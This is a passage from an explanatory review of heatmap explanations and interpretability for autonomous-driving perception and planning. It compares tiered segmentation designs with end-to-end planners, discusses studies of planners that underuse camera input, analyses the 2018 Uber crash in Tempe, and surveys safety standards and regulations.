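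People sometimes find unknown cues by looking at heatmaps, as Li and colleagues did with the watermark on photographs of cartons. That watermark was about as easy to find as an unknown cue can be, because it was visible, compact and in the same form in many images. Such successes also make the method look better than it is, because nobody can report a cue that everyone missed. In the user study mentioned earlier, standard heatmaps didn't help people predict a network's behaviour.

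### Checks for a single heatmap

Suppose a heatmap for a woman on a bicycle marks the bicycle, and a developer wants to know whether to believe it. These checks need no new training:

1. Compute the map for "person" on the same request region. If it looks the same as the map for "rider", it can't explain why the network chose one label over the other.
2. Scramble only the last layers and compute the map again, keeping the signs. It should change, but a bigger change doesn't make it a better map.
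3. Hide the bicycle, then hide an unmarked area of the same size at a similar distance from the rider. The score should fall further in the first case, and it should do so with at least two different fillers.
4. Make the photograph slightly brighter or darker. If the label stays the same but the marks move, the map is too unstable to interpret.

Grid saliency needs the third check in reverse, because the network might have recognized the rider just as well with the road visible as with the bicycle. With everything else hidden, the developer should show the network the rider and the bicycle, and then the rider and an unmarked area the same size as the bicycle.

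If the map fails the first two checks, the developer has reason to discard it as an explanation of the label. If it passes all four, the bicycle probably mattered in this photograph, but the developer still needs photographs of people pushing bicycles to find out what rule the network has learned. Before testing those, the developer should write down which label to expect if the rule requires only contact with the bicycle.

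## Does segmenting the scene first make a driving system explainable?

Engineers can split a driving system into stages and inspect what passes between them, instead of computing heatmaps for a finished network. Hofmarcher, Unterthiner, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) recommend this in *Visual Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving Using Semantic Segmentation*. In their "tiered" design, a segmentation network labels every pixel, and a separate, interpretable system uses the labels to decide how to drive. The alternative is an end-to-end planner, a network that turns camera input into a driving action or trajectory without a fixed, human-readable stage in between.

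Hofmarcher and colleagues argue that nobody can explain a driving decision without first knowing how the system classified what was in front of it. For camera images, that means a class for every pixel. If a car fails to brake for a woman on a bicycle, the label map shows whether the system classified her as a rider, a person or part of a building. They want such explanations for lawyers and insurers as well as for engineers.

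### A segmenter that fits in a car

The design works only if the segmenter can keep up with traffic on the modest computer in a production car. Hofmarcher and colleagues propose a real-time architecture for this purpose. An earlier network from the same group gives concrete figures. Treml, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2016), in *Speeding up Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, built it from three parts:

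1. An encoder, adapted from the small image classifier SqueezeNet, shrinks the image while picking out objects.
2. Four parallel filters examine the result. Each samples it at a different spacing, so the network takes in surroundings at several scales.
3. A decoder enlarges the result again and adds fine detail from the encoder's early layers, which sharpens the outlines.

The network reached an mIoU of 59.8% on the Cityscapes test images, slightly above the 58.3% of ENet, an earlier network for small devices. On a Tegra X1, an Nvidia chip for such devices, it processed 11.6 images per second at 640 by 360 pixels, but only 2.6 per second at 1280 by 720. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.2 metres between images at the lower resolution and 5.4 metres at the higher one.

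The network probably didn't reach this accuracy at the higher speed, since Treml and colleagues trained it on full Cityscapes images of 2048 by 1024 pixels and presumably tested it on them too. IoU also varied widely between classes, from 96.9% for road to 42.6% for rider and 18.8% for truck. A planner relying on these labels would often have received a wrong description of a cyclist, though an engineer could have seen the error.

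### What the label map explains

Splitting a driving system into a segmenter and a planner makes it easier to locate a fault. Suppose the car drives too close to someone pushing a bicycle, and the segmentation map labels that person "rider". An engineer can correct the label by hand and run the planner again. If the car now keeps its distance, the segmenter caused the error. If it still drives too close, the planner also has a fault.

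This works only if the planner gets its information about the scene from the map alone. Engineers may also want to pass it some of the segmenter's internal features, because they contain more detail. The planner could then act on something the map doesn't show, so correcting the map would no longer be a fair test.

A more basic limit is that the map shows how the segmenter labelled the scene, but not why. The removal study suggested that a network sometimes recognises a road by the cars on it, and the map looks the same as it would if the network had recognised the road by its surface. The map would reveal the error on an empty road, but only once the car was already driving there. Finding the dependence beforehand takes the same heatmaps and removal tests as for any other segmenter.

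So the tiered design makes the step from labels to driving explainable, but leaves the step from pixels to labels as opaque as before. This is still useful, because why a region got its label is a much narrower question than why the car acted as it did.

### The case for planning end to end

A label map discards information that a driver would use. A car with its brake lights on and a parked car are both labeled "car", and a pedestrian waving the driver through is labeled "person". Engineers can add more outputs for distance, speed or gestures, but they have to know in advance what the planner will need. An end-to-end planner can learn from driving data which information to use.

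It also doesn't need outlined images. In *TuringPAI* (2026), the Foundation Model Team at the Chinese carmaker XPeng trained a planner on about 298,000 hours of recorded driving. At the Cityscapes pace, annotators would finish fewer than 200,000 finely outlined images in that many hours.

The end-to-end networks that Hofmarcher and colleagues cite handled tasks such as steering and lane keeping. Much current research concerns vision-language-action models, which build on networks pre-trained on images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, summarises them as

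action = H( F(x) ),

where F is the pre-trained network, H is a part that generates the action, and x is everything the model receives. That includes camera images but can also include text instructions and the car's own state, such as its speed.

Speed is no longer a good argument against the end-to-end design, because in-car hardware is now fast enough to run it. XPeng's TuringPAI-Drive planner processes input from seven cameras and produces 12 trajectories per second on a single chip in the car, and the company has scheduled it for release to customers. One carmaker's plans don't prove that the tiered design is obsolete.

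### Choosing a number to explain

A planned trajectory, like a segmented image, has no single score from which to compute a heatmap. TuringPAI-Drive outputs 72 points covering the next six seconds, so someone has to decide which property of those points to explain.

The choice of which score to explain matters because a plan can have several causes. One could use the distance the car plans to cover in six seconds to explain why it slows down, and its sideways displacement to explain why it swerves. A red light should dominate the map for distance, and a cyclist at the edge of the lane should dominate the map for displacement. A score that mixes the two would make these causes harder to tell apart.

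Integrated Gradients then compares the real input x with a baseline b, such as a black image. If S is the chosen score, the value of pixel i is

R_i = (x_i − b_i) · (average of ∂S/∂x_i on the way from b to x),

and the values add up to S(x) − S(b). Suppose the planner would cover 55 metres with black images and 40 metres with the real ones. The pixels then share out a difference of −15 metres, and those with negative values are the ones that shorten the plan.

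*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) uses a search instead. It divides the images from all cameras into small regions of similar pixels, pools them, and looks for an ordered list of regions that maximises

Σ F(first r regions), summed over r,

where F measures how well a set of regions explains the planned trajectory. The first region counts in every term of the sum, so the search favours lists that start with the most informative regions. Pooling the cameras lets a cyclist in the right-hand view compete directly with a traffic light in the front view.

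### Masking tests for driving actions

In *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict which of four actions are possible in a street scene: moving forward, slowing down, turning left and turning right. More than one can be possible at once.

Their explanation method, SNNA, corrects a weakness of raw attention maps. An attention weight only scales the vector that a tile passes on, so a large weight means little if the vector is short. A tile with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes about 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. For each layer, SNNA therefore computes

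layer map = average of max( A · ‖v‖ · ∂f/∂A, 0 ) + I,

where A is the attention weight, ‖v‖ the length of the vector and f the score of the action. The average runs over the layer's parallel sets of attention weights. The identity matrix I accounts for the information that bypasses the attention step. SNNA multiplies the maps of all layers together, then multiplies the result by a gradient averaged over five noisy copies of the image.

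To test the maps, Zhu and colleagues took 1,000 images and masked up to 20% of each, starting with the areas the map ranked highest. They summed the accuracy at each stage, so a lower total means the map's top-ranked areas mattered more. They masked in three ways: painting over the pixels with an average colour, setting the tiles' vectors to zero, and setting the tiles' attention weights to zero.

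| Method | Pixels | Tile vectors | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 673 | 681 | 711 |
| Best of the other four methods | 652 | 653 | 653 |
| SNNA | 644 | 643 | 650 |

SNNA came first each time, but its lead over the next-best method was only 0.5% to 1.5%, and the table doesn't include the spread. It also has no score for masking random areas, so we can't tell how much of the loss in accuracy depends on which areas are masked. Because the test measures accuracy over all four actions together, it can't show whether the map for "slow down" explains slowing down in particular.

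The title's "noise-free" claim is harder to support. In one example, Zhu and colleagues criticise the raw attention map for marking flower beds and a distant traffic sign, which they consider unrelated to the decision to move forward. The flower beds are probably unrelated, but a network might well use a traffic sign. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it remains an open question whether the marked pixels determined the decision.

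### Seven cameras and one trajectory

The attribution study in *TuringPAI* examines a system closer to one that people will ride in. TuringPAI-Drive compresses the camera images into a small set of vectors before they reach the language model, and XPeng's researchers wanted to know whether this loses important visual cues. They applied Integrated Gradients to the planned trajectory, with and without the compression, and compared the attribution maps for all seven cameras.

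The main text shows two left turns, one by day and one at night. In the daytime scene, both versions marked the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. At night, both marked the traffic light and parts of the SUV ahead. The compressed version tended to mark less of the sky, vegetation and buildings. In one view, it marked a road user at the front left who was less apparent in the other map. An appendix adds five scenes, including a car cutting in and dense traffic on a bridge.

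The maps are plausible, and the researchers describe the comparison as qualitative. They did not mask the marked areas to see whether the trajectory changed. They also don't explain how they turned 72 points into one score, so a reader can't tell whether the cyclist affected the steering, the speed or both.

The agreement between the two versions is also weaker evidence than it looks. The scrambling test showed that Integrated Gradients maps retain features of the photograph itself, so two networks that receive the same photograph may produce similar maps even if they use it differently.

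The choice of baseline could matter most at night. Zhu and colleagues point out that with a black baseline, black objects get no importance, because x_i − b_i is zero for a black pixel. They consider this a fatal flaw for driving, where black cars and dark clothing are common. *TuringPAI* doesn't name its baseline, but it reports weaker responses in the dark parts of the night scene. If the baseline was black, the formula would produce weak responses there even for a planner that relied heavily on a pedestrian in a dark coat. Repeating the analysis with a white or blurred baseline would show whether the baseline caused them.

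### Planners that barely use the image

Some planners hardly rely on the image, but none of these maps reveal that, because they only show which pixels mattered relative to other pixels.

*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Impromptu-VLA, which receives one front camera image and text giving the car's state and its last three seconds of motion. On recorded drives, the planned path deviated from the real one by 0.311 metres on average. Without the image, it deviated by 0.333 metres, 7.1% more. Someone who measured only this error might not notice that the camera had failed.

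In a simulator where the model's decisions affected what happened next, removing the image lowered the safety score by 14.6%. The share of scenarios with a collision rose only from 76.6% to 79.3%, but the model already crashed in most scenarios with the image. Reducing the image's resolution by 90% lowered the safety score by 31.5%, more than removing the image did, so the image did influence the driving.

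*EgoDyn-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand the motion of the car they are in, reports a similar result. Every model performed better when given motion data, and the models then made little use of the images.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough diagnosis in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. They studied Alpamayo-1.5, a model that receives four camera views and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and then generates a trajectory. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of its trajectories hit the obstacle. Yet a linear decoder could detect almost perfectly from the model's visual features whether an obstacle was present.

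The model still failed when it could replan while approaching a stopped vehicle. With the vehicle placed 40 metres ahead, the model had a frontal collision in about four out of five drives, compared with one in four without the vehicle. Gentle braking would have been enough to avoid hitting the stopped vehicle.

Cercola and colleagues altered one input at a time to find out what controlled the plan. Removing the car's past motion changed the planned movement along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the written reasoning for another text changed it least. They also turned a stopped vehicle sideways, which raised the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop from 10% to 99% but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 metres.

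Some of this dependence on past motion is legitimate. Without the car's speed as an input, a planner can't calculate how far the car will travel in the next six seconds, so removing it is bound to change the planned distance a lot. Cercola and colleagues also found that on real recordings the planned distance followed the car's speed and had almost no correlation with the distance to a stationary object ahead, though most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb, which required no braking. The collisions are much better evidence of a fault than either of these comparisons, although all the obstacles were simulated.

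To test whether the model could brake at all, Cercola and colleagues left its weights unchanged but added a penalty during trajectory generation for planning to drive past a safe stopping point. With the obstacle's exact position supplied, the penalty cut the share of trajectories that hit it from 58.1% to 14.5%. In 24 simulated drives that required braking for a stopped car, collisions fell from 13 to none. The model could represent the obstacle and produce a safe stop, but its representation of the obstacle had too little influence on whether it stopped.

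A heatmap could easily miss this fault. If the obstacle is the most influential part of the image, a faithful map will mark it brightly, even if the image as a whole barely affects the speed. Rescaling the map for display then hides how small the effect is. Integrated Gradients can partly solve this, because one can also apply it to the motion inputs and compare their share of the planned distance with the pixels' share. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) draws the same distinction inside an end-to-end planner by separating the features that are active in a scene from those that influenced the chosen trajectory.

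Withholding the car's speed does not clearly solve the problem. VaVAM, which plans from video without being given the car's speed, collided in the same scenes and at the same rate as Alpamayo-1.5, and it left the road in most of its drives.

### Finding the fault in each design

None of these studies compares a tiered and an end-to-end system trained on the same data, so the evidence doesn't show which drives more safely. But an engineer would investigate an error differently in each design.

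| Question | Tiered system | End-to-end planner |
|---|---|---|
| What did it take the object to be? | Read the label map | Train a decoder on its internal features |
| Which pixels led to that? | Heatmap for the region's label | Heatmap for the trajectory, which has no label in between |
| Did the object affect the plan? | Erase it from the label map and plan again | Render the scene with and without it |
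| Where did the error arise? | Correct the map and plan again | Change one input at a time |

The first row favours tiers more than it seems to, because the planner receives the label map, whereas a decoder shows only that the information exists somewhere in the network. In Alpamayo-1.5, that information was present but had little effect.

A tiered planner could have the same fault if it also learned from data and received the car's speed, because it might rely on the speed instead of the label map. But an engineer could test for this easily, without a photorealistic simulator, by drawing an obstacle on the label map of an empty road and checking whether the car brakes.

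Structured input also allows explanations in terms other than pixels. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) describes a planner that works from information about nearby road users, lanes, the map and the route. For each trajectory, six small, separate networks estimate how much pressure each of six driving rules puts on the plan. These estimates are closer than a heatmap to what an accident investigator would want to know. But the networks don't influence the driving, so their estimates could be wrong without any visible effect on the car.

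The repair that Cercola and colleagues propose brings part of the tiered design back into an end-to-end planner. In one version, small decoders use the model's visual features to estimate whether an obstacle is present and how far away it is, and the braking penalty uses those values. An engineer can inspect both values, and they demonstrably change the plan. At simulated sites not used to train the decoders, the best version cut the share of trajectories that hit the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%. The repair did not carry over to a second simulator with a different visual style. Even after retraining there, the decoders were better at telling a vehicle from an empty road than at telling a stopped vehicle from a moving one, and the decision to brake depends on the latter.

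## What can these explanations contribute to the safety of driving perception?

A network can rely on a spurious cue for a long time without causing harm. If it recognises riders by their contact with a bicycle, its labels stay right as long as the people touching bicycles are riding them. It mislabels someone only when the cue is missing or misplaced, for example when a woman gets off and pushes her bicycle across the road. The wrong label becomes a hazard only if the planner acts on it, perhaps by predicting that she will ride along the lane.

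### From a cue to a hazard

For encounters of one kind, these steps multiply:

hazard rate = P(cue misleads) · P(wrong label, if the cue misleads) · P(dangerous plan, if the label is wrong).

In an invented example, one in 50 people with a bicycle is pushing it, the network labels 30% of those people "rider", and the planner responds dangerously to 1% of the wrong labels. The hazard rate is then 0.02 · 0.30 · 0.01, or 6 in 100,000 encounters with a person who has a bicycle.

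A heatmap that marks the bicycle suggests that the second factor may be high but doesn't give its value. A heatmap of the segmenter carries no information about the first factor, which depends on the streets, or the third, which depends on the planner.

Error rates measured with planted cues don't transfer to real driving either. In the bird experiment by Achara and colleagues, the planted cue pointed to the wrong label in half of the test images. If it did so in only one of every 50 images, the same network would presumably make far fewer errors because of it.

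If a system has no failures in n independent, randomly chosen encounters, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 6 in 100,000 therefore takes about 50,000 encounters without a failure. A developer who inspected heatmaps for all 500 Cityscapes validation images and found nothing odd could conclude, at best, that fewer than 0.6% of similar images give an odd-looking heatmap, which does not measure the rate of wrong labels or collisions.

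### A woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs from the car's logs how the software classified her. The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

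| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

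The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it ignored those positions whenever the label changed. After each change, it treated the woman as stationary or, a moment later, as traffic moving along the next lane. It never labelled her "pedestrian". The NTSB attributes this to the absence of a crosswalk there and to a design that did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. The error resembles a learned dependence on context, in this case the crosswalk, but the NTSB describes it as a gap in the design.

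Even with the wrong label "bicycle", the car could have stopped if the software had predicted that the object would keep moving across the road. The car was about 50 metres from the woman when the software first gave her that label, and a rough calculation from the car's speed and the software's braking limits gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes.

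The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of false alarms. By then, the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, whose job was to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit the woman at 39 miles (63 km) per hour.

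The investigators reached this finding from logged labels, predicted paths and speeds, without using a heatmap. A heatmap of the camera image could not have explained the early labels, because they came from radar and lidar, and the woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact.

### Finding failure conditions during development

In their systematic review, Kuznietsov and colleagues sort 84 papers on explainable driving systems into five classes of use:

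- interpretable design, in which people can follow the model itself;
- surrogate models, which imitate an opaque model in a simpler form;
- monitoring, in which an interpretable model checks another model's output;
- auxiliary explanations, such as heatmaps and attention weights;
- validation, in which interpretable methods generate difficult test scenarios.

Most heatmaps for perception are auxiliary explanations. Kuznietsov and colleagues judge that such explanations usually reveal too little about a decision to improve safety, and they call heatmaps potentially fragile and unreliable.

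The review's tables, which cover every class except validation, list seven papers with a user study, and none of them concerns perception. The review therefore contains no test of whether heatmaps help developers find more faults in a perception network.

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 experts on explainable AI ("XAI") and certification. The paper concludes that explanations can help developers by revealing biases and failures. But most of the experts' organisations had not made such methods a standard part of development, partly because the benefit didn't seem to justify the cost. Practitioners often chose a method because it was easy to use, even when they doubted its reliability. The experts were recruited from the interviewers' own professional networks, so the sample may favour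 people already interested in explanations.

A developer looking for dangerous conditions may learn more from a surrogate model than from a heatmap. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe one by Ponn and colleagues that uses facts about the surroundings to predict how well a camera-based detector will perform, then ranks those facts by influence. If darkness ranked high, the developer would know to test at night. A heatmap can't single out darkness because darkness, like blur, covers the whole image.

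In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), who all work for the chipmaker NVIDIA, tested how well such a ranking works as a screen. They altered 1,996 recorded driving clips in seven ways, including fog, darkness and motion blur, and measured how far this shifted a driving model's planned path. They then fitted a second model to predict the shift and used SHAP to rank the features behind each prediction.

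They looked in particular at silent failures, in which the end of the planned path moved by more than a metre while the driving model's written reasoning stayed the same. SHAP placed the alteration among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases. Some of the ranking's errors may come from the second model, which explained only 12% of the variation in the shifts.

Comparing altered and unaltered clips directly worked better than the explanations, because it showed an effect for all seven alterations. When developers can create a condition they suspect matters, it is therefore better to test it directly than to rely on an explanation. Explanations are more useful for suggesting conditions that nobody had thought to create.

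### Choosing data and checking a repair

When a heatmap suggests that a network relies on spurious evidence, it can also guide the choice of new training images. The review by Kuznietsov and colleagues describes how Nowak and colleagues trained a network to find charging points for electric buses. They used heatmaps to identify predictions that relied on spurious evidence, then varied the training images accordingly to make the network more robust. For street scenes, developers could similarly collect photographs of people pushing bicycles or edit existing ones.

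A heatmap explains a prediction for an image the developer already has, so it can't show which scenes are missing from the dataset. If every pedestrian in a dataset used a crosswalk, the heatmaps for pedestrians might highlight crosswalks, but this would look as reasonable as heatmaps for riders that highlight bicycles. The review also cites Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that driving systems were more likely to miss pedestrians who are children or have darker skin. Finding such a gap requires counting errors separately for each group.

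Deciding how many images of each scene to collect also requires counting how often the scene occurs on the road. During the Tempe investigation, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists near the crash site in 24 hours, though the NTSB warns that a nearby concert probably inflated the numbers. Uber's cars had already driven that test route about 50,000 times. A scene rare enough to be absent from a large dataset can still occur on a route that a fleet drives every day.

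After retraining, a developer can compute the heatmaps again to see whether the network still depends on the cue, but they are weak evidence on their own. For traffic signs, Grad-CAM suggested that a planted cue had made a network give more weight to the sign, and several methods that reduced reliance on one cue increased reliance on another. The developer should first measure whether the error rate for people pushing bicycles has fallen. A heatmap can then help show whether the network has stopped relying on contact with the bicycle or has only learned the new photographs.

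Running the complete system through the scene again is a better check on a repair. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This claim covers every step from label to braking, but it comes from the company itself and concerns a single scene.

Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its standard emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. That system had been inactive while Uber's software was driving. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo chose the variations itself instead of sampling them from real traffic, so the three collisions don't give a failure rate for the road. The simulation also assumed ideal sensors, so it didn't test perception.

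### Monitoring in operation

Some researchers have used heatmaps as an alarm in the car. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a traffic sign monitor, developed by Hacker and colleagues, that stores a typical occlusion map for each kind of sign. When the network recognises a sign, the monitor computes a new map and measures its distance from the stored one. A large distance suggests that the network has relied on unusual evidence.

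Traffic signs suit this method because every stop sign has the same design. Riders have no typical map because they may be near or far, partly hidden, or seen from behind. The stored maps also come from the network that the monitor is supposed to check. If the network has always relied on the pole below the sign, the stored map includes the pole, so the monitor won't flag that reliance. It will raise an alarm only when the pole is missing, which could still be useful.

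Computing time is another obstacle. Each occlusion map described earlier takes 197 runs of the network, and in Tempe 5.6 seconds passed between first detection and impact. The warning score for label flips takes much less computation, but it misses errors that the network makes with confidence.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a monitor that explains how operating conditions affect the reliability of perception. The monitor uses fuzzy logic, which works with gradual categories instead of sharp thresholds. In tests on recorded driving, it increased safety more than other monitors did while still letting the car carry out its task. The paper also identifies conditions in which perception works reliably and uses those results to argue for the safety of the whole system. A car can respond to such an explanation by slowing down when conditions are unfavourable,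 but it is much less clear what it should do when a heatmap looks odd.

### Investigating after an incident

Investigators need to know which component failed first, and they could mostly determine this from the Tempe logs. If a camera network had labelled the woman "bicycle", a heatmap might have helped them find out what that label relied on. They could have run the recorded frames through the same version of the network, computed a map for the label, and then erased the bicycle to see whether the label changed. This requires the original frames and the exact software, so a manufacturer has to store both before anything goes wrong.

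The evidence on whether explanations can find the cause of a failure is discouraging. In one silent failure, Priyadershi and colleagues changed the brightness of a clip in which the car was approaching a stop signal, and the planned path moved by 32 metres. SHAP ranked the brightness change eighth, behind features such as the shape of the path. The researchers also fitted a causal model, a diagram of arrows from causes to effects, but the anomaly it found was a symptom further down the causal chain.

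Over the whole dataset, they tried to infer which alteration they had made from its effects further down the chain. Their guesses were right 30.4% of the time, slightly below the 30.8% they would have got by always naming the most common alteration.

Even a successful investigation explains only one event. The Tempe timeline shows how the labels contributed to one death, but not how often the software misclassified people on other nights without the car hitting them.

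### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for example because the system could never recognise a certain kind of road user. Fresz and colleagues report that it recommends analysing how interpretable machine-learning software is, to show that its decisions rest on relevant data rather than artefacts. This makes searching for spurious cues a recognised part of development, and developers can use the analysis as a pass/fail criterion in their tests.

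When Kuznietsov and colleagues wrote their review, ISO was still preparing a document on AI in road vehicles, which it has since published as ISO/PAS 8800:2024. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, the document counts explainability among the properties that matter for safety. It also describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a weakness, which causes an AI error that spreads through the system. Manufacturers have to identify the errors and weaknesses in such chains and look for gaps in their datasets.

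Priyadershi and colleagues turned these and other requirements into 19 criteria. For each of six explanation methods, they asked whether its type of output could ever meet each criterion. Grad-CAM fully met two criteria, partly met three and failed 14. SHAP fully met four and failed nine. Causal models fully met 16 and failed none. They judged Grad-CAM suitable only for verifying a finished model, because a map of important pixels doesn't show what causes what.

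This scoring needs some caution because Priyadershi and colleagues did it themselves, and they acknowledge that a less demanding reading of "causal" would have narrowed the differences between methods. They also scored the form of the output, not its accuracy. Causal models scored best, but the one they fitted found paths to the planned trajectory for only three of the seven alterations in the main results, and for four with a less strict statistical threshold.

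The six methods do not include occlusion or object removal, which would probably have scored better than Grad-CAM. Shetty and colleagues erased cars from images and found that the label of the road changed. This measures the effect of an intervention, which is the kind of evidence the criteria require, but only for the step from image to label.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation centres on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft of a companion regulation, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

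GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the new UN Regulation as number 185. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the companion Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to set up a safety management system, run virtual, track and real-road tests, document a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after release. In March, Japan's representative said the drafts relied more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

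ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists the EU, the US and China among the framework's supporters and gives late July 2026 as the expected date for the regulation to enter into force. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

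None of these summaries mentions heatmaps. But a safety case is an argument, not a fixed list of tests, so a manufacturer can presumably include heatmaps in it, and the assessor then has to decide how much they prove.

### Useful evidence or false confidence?

One argument for including explanations in a safety case is that test results alone are also incomplete. A network may pass every test because the test images contain the same spurious cue as the training images. If a heatmap marks that cue, the manufacturer has a reason to test the network without it. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that even methods that fail their criteria can suggest triggers and help investigators set priorities, as long as nobody presents the result as the main evidence of cause and effect.

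However, plausible maps could reassure people without good reason. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that attention weights can look right while misrepresenting the decision, which may lead people to trust a system too much or too little. They consider explanations computed after the fact insufficient for regulators and courts. Fresz and colleagues expect explanations to have little impact on certification, which depends on comprehensive and correct information. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) likewise concludes that assurance must rest more on data.

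Both sides have a point, because a heatmap can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out. If a map marks the bicycle and the network then mislabels people who push bicycles, the manufacturer has found a real weakness, even if the map was not faithful in every detail. If a map marks only the person, the network may still depend on something the method missed, such as the blurred backgrounds that heatmaps failed to reveal in tests by Adebayo and colleagues. A manufacturer can therefore use heatmaps to find more weaknesses to test for, but should not skip a test because a heatmap looks clean.

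In a safety case, the entry for people pushing bicycles would then start by citing the heatmap as the reason for concern. The evidence that the car is safe would be how many such people were in the test, how many the network mislabelled, and what the car did each time.
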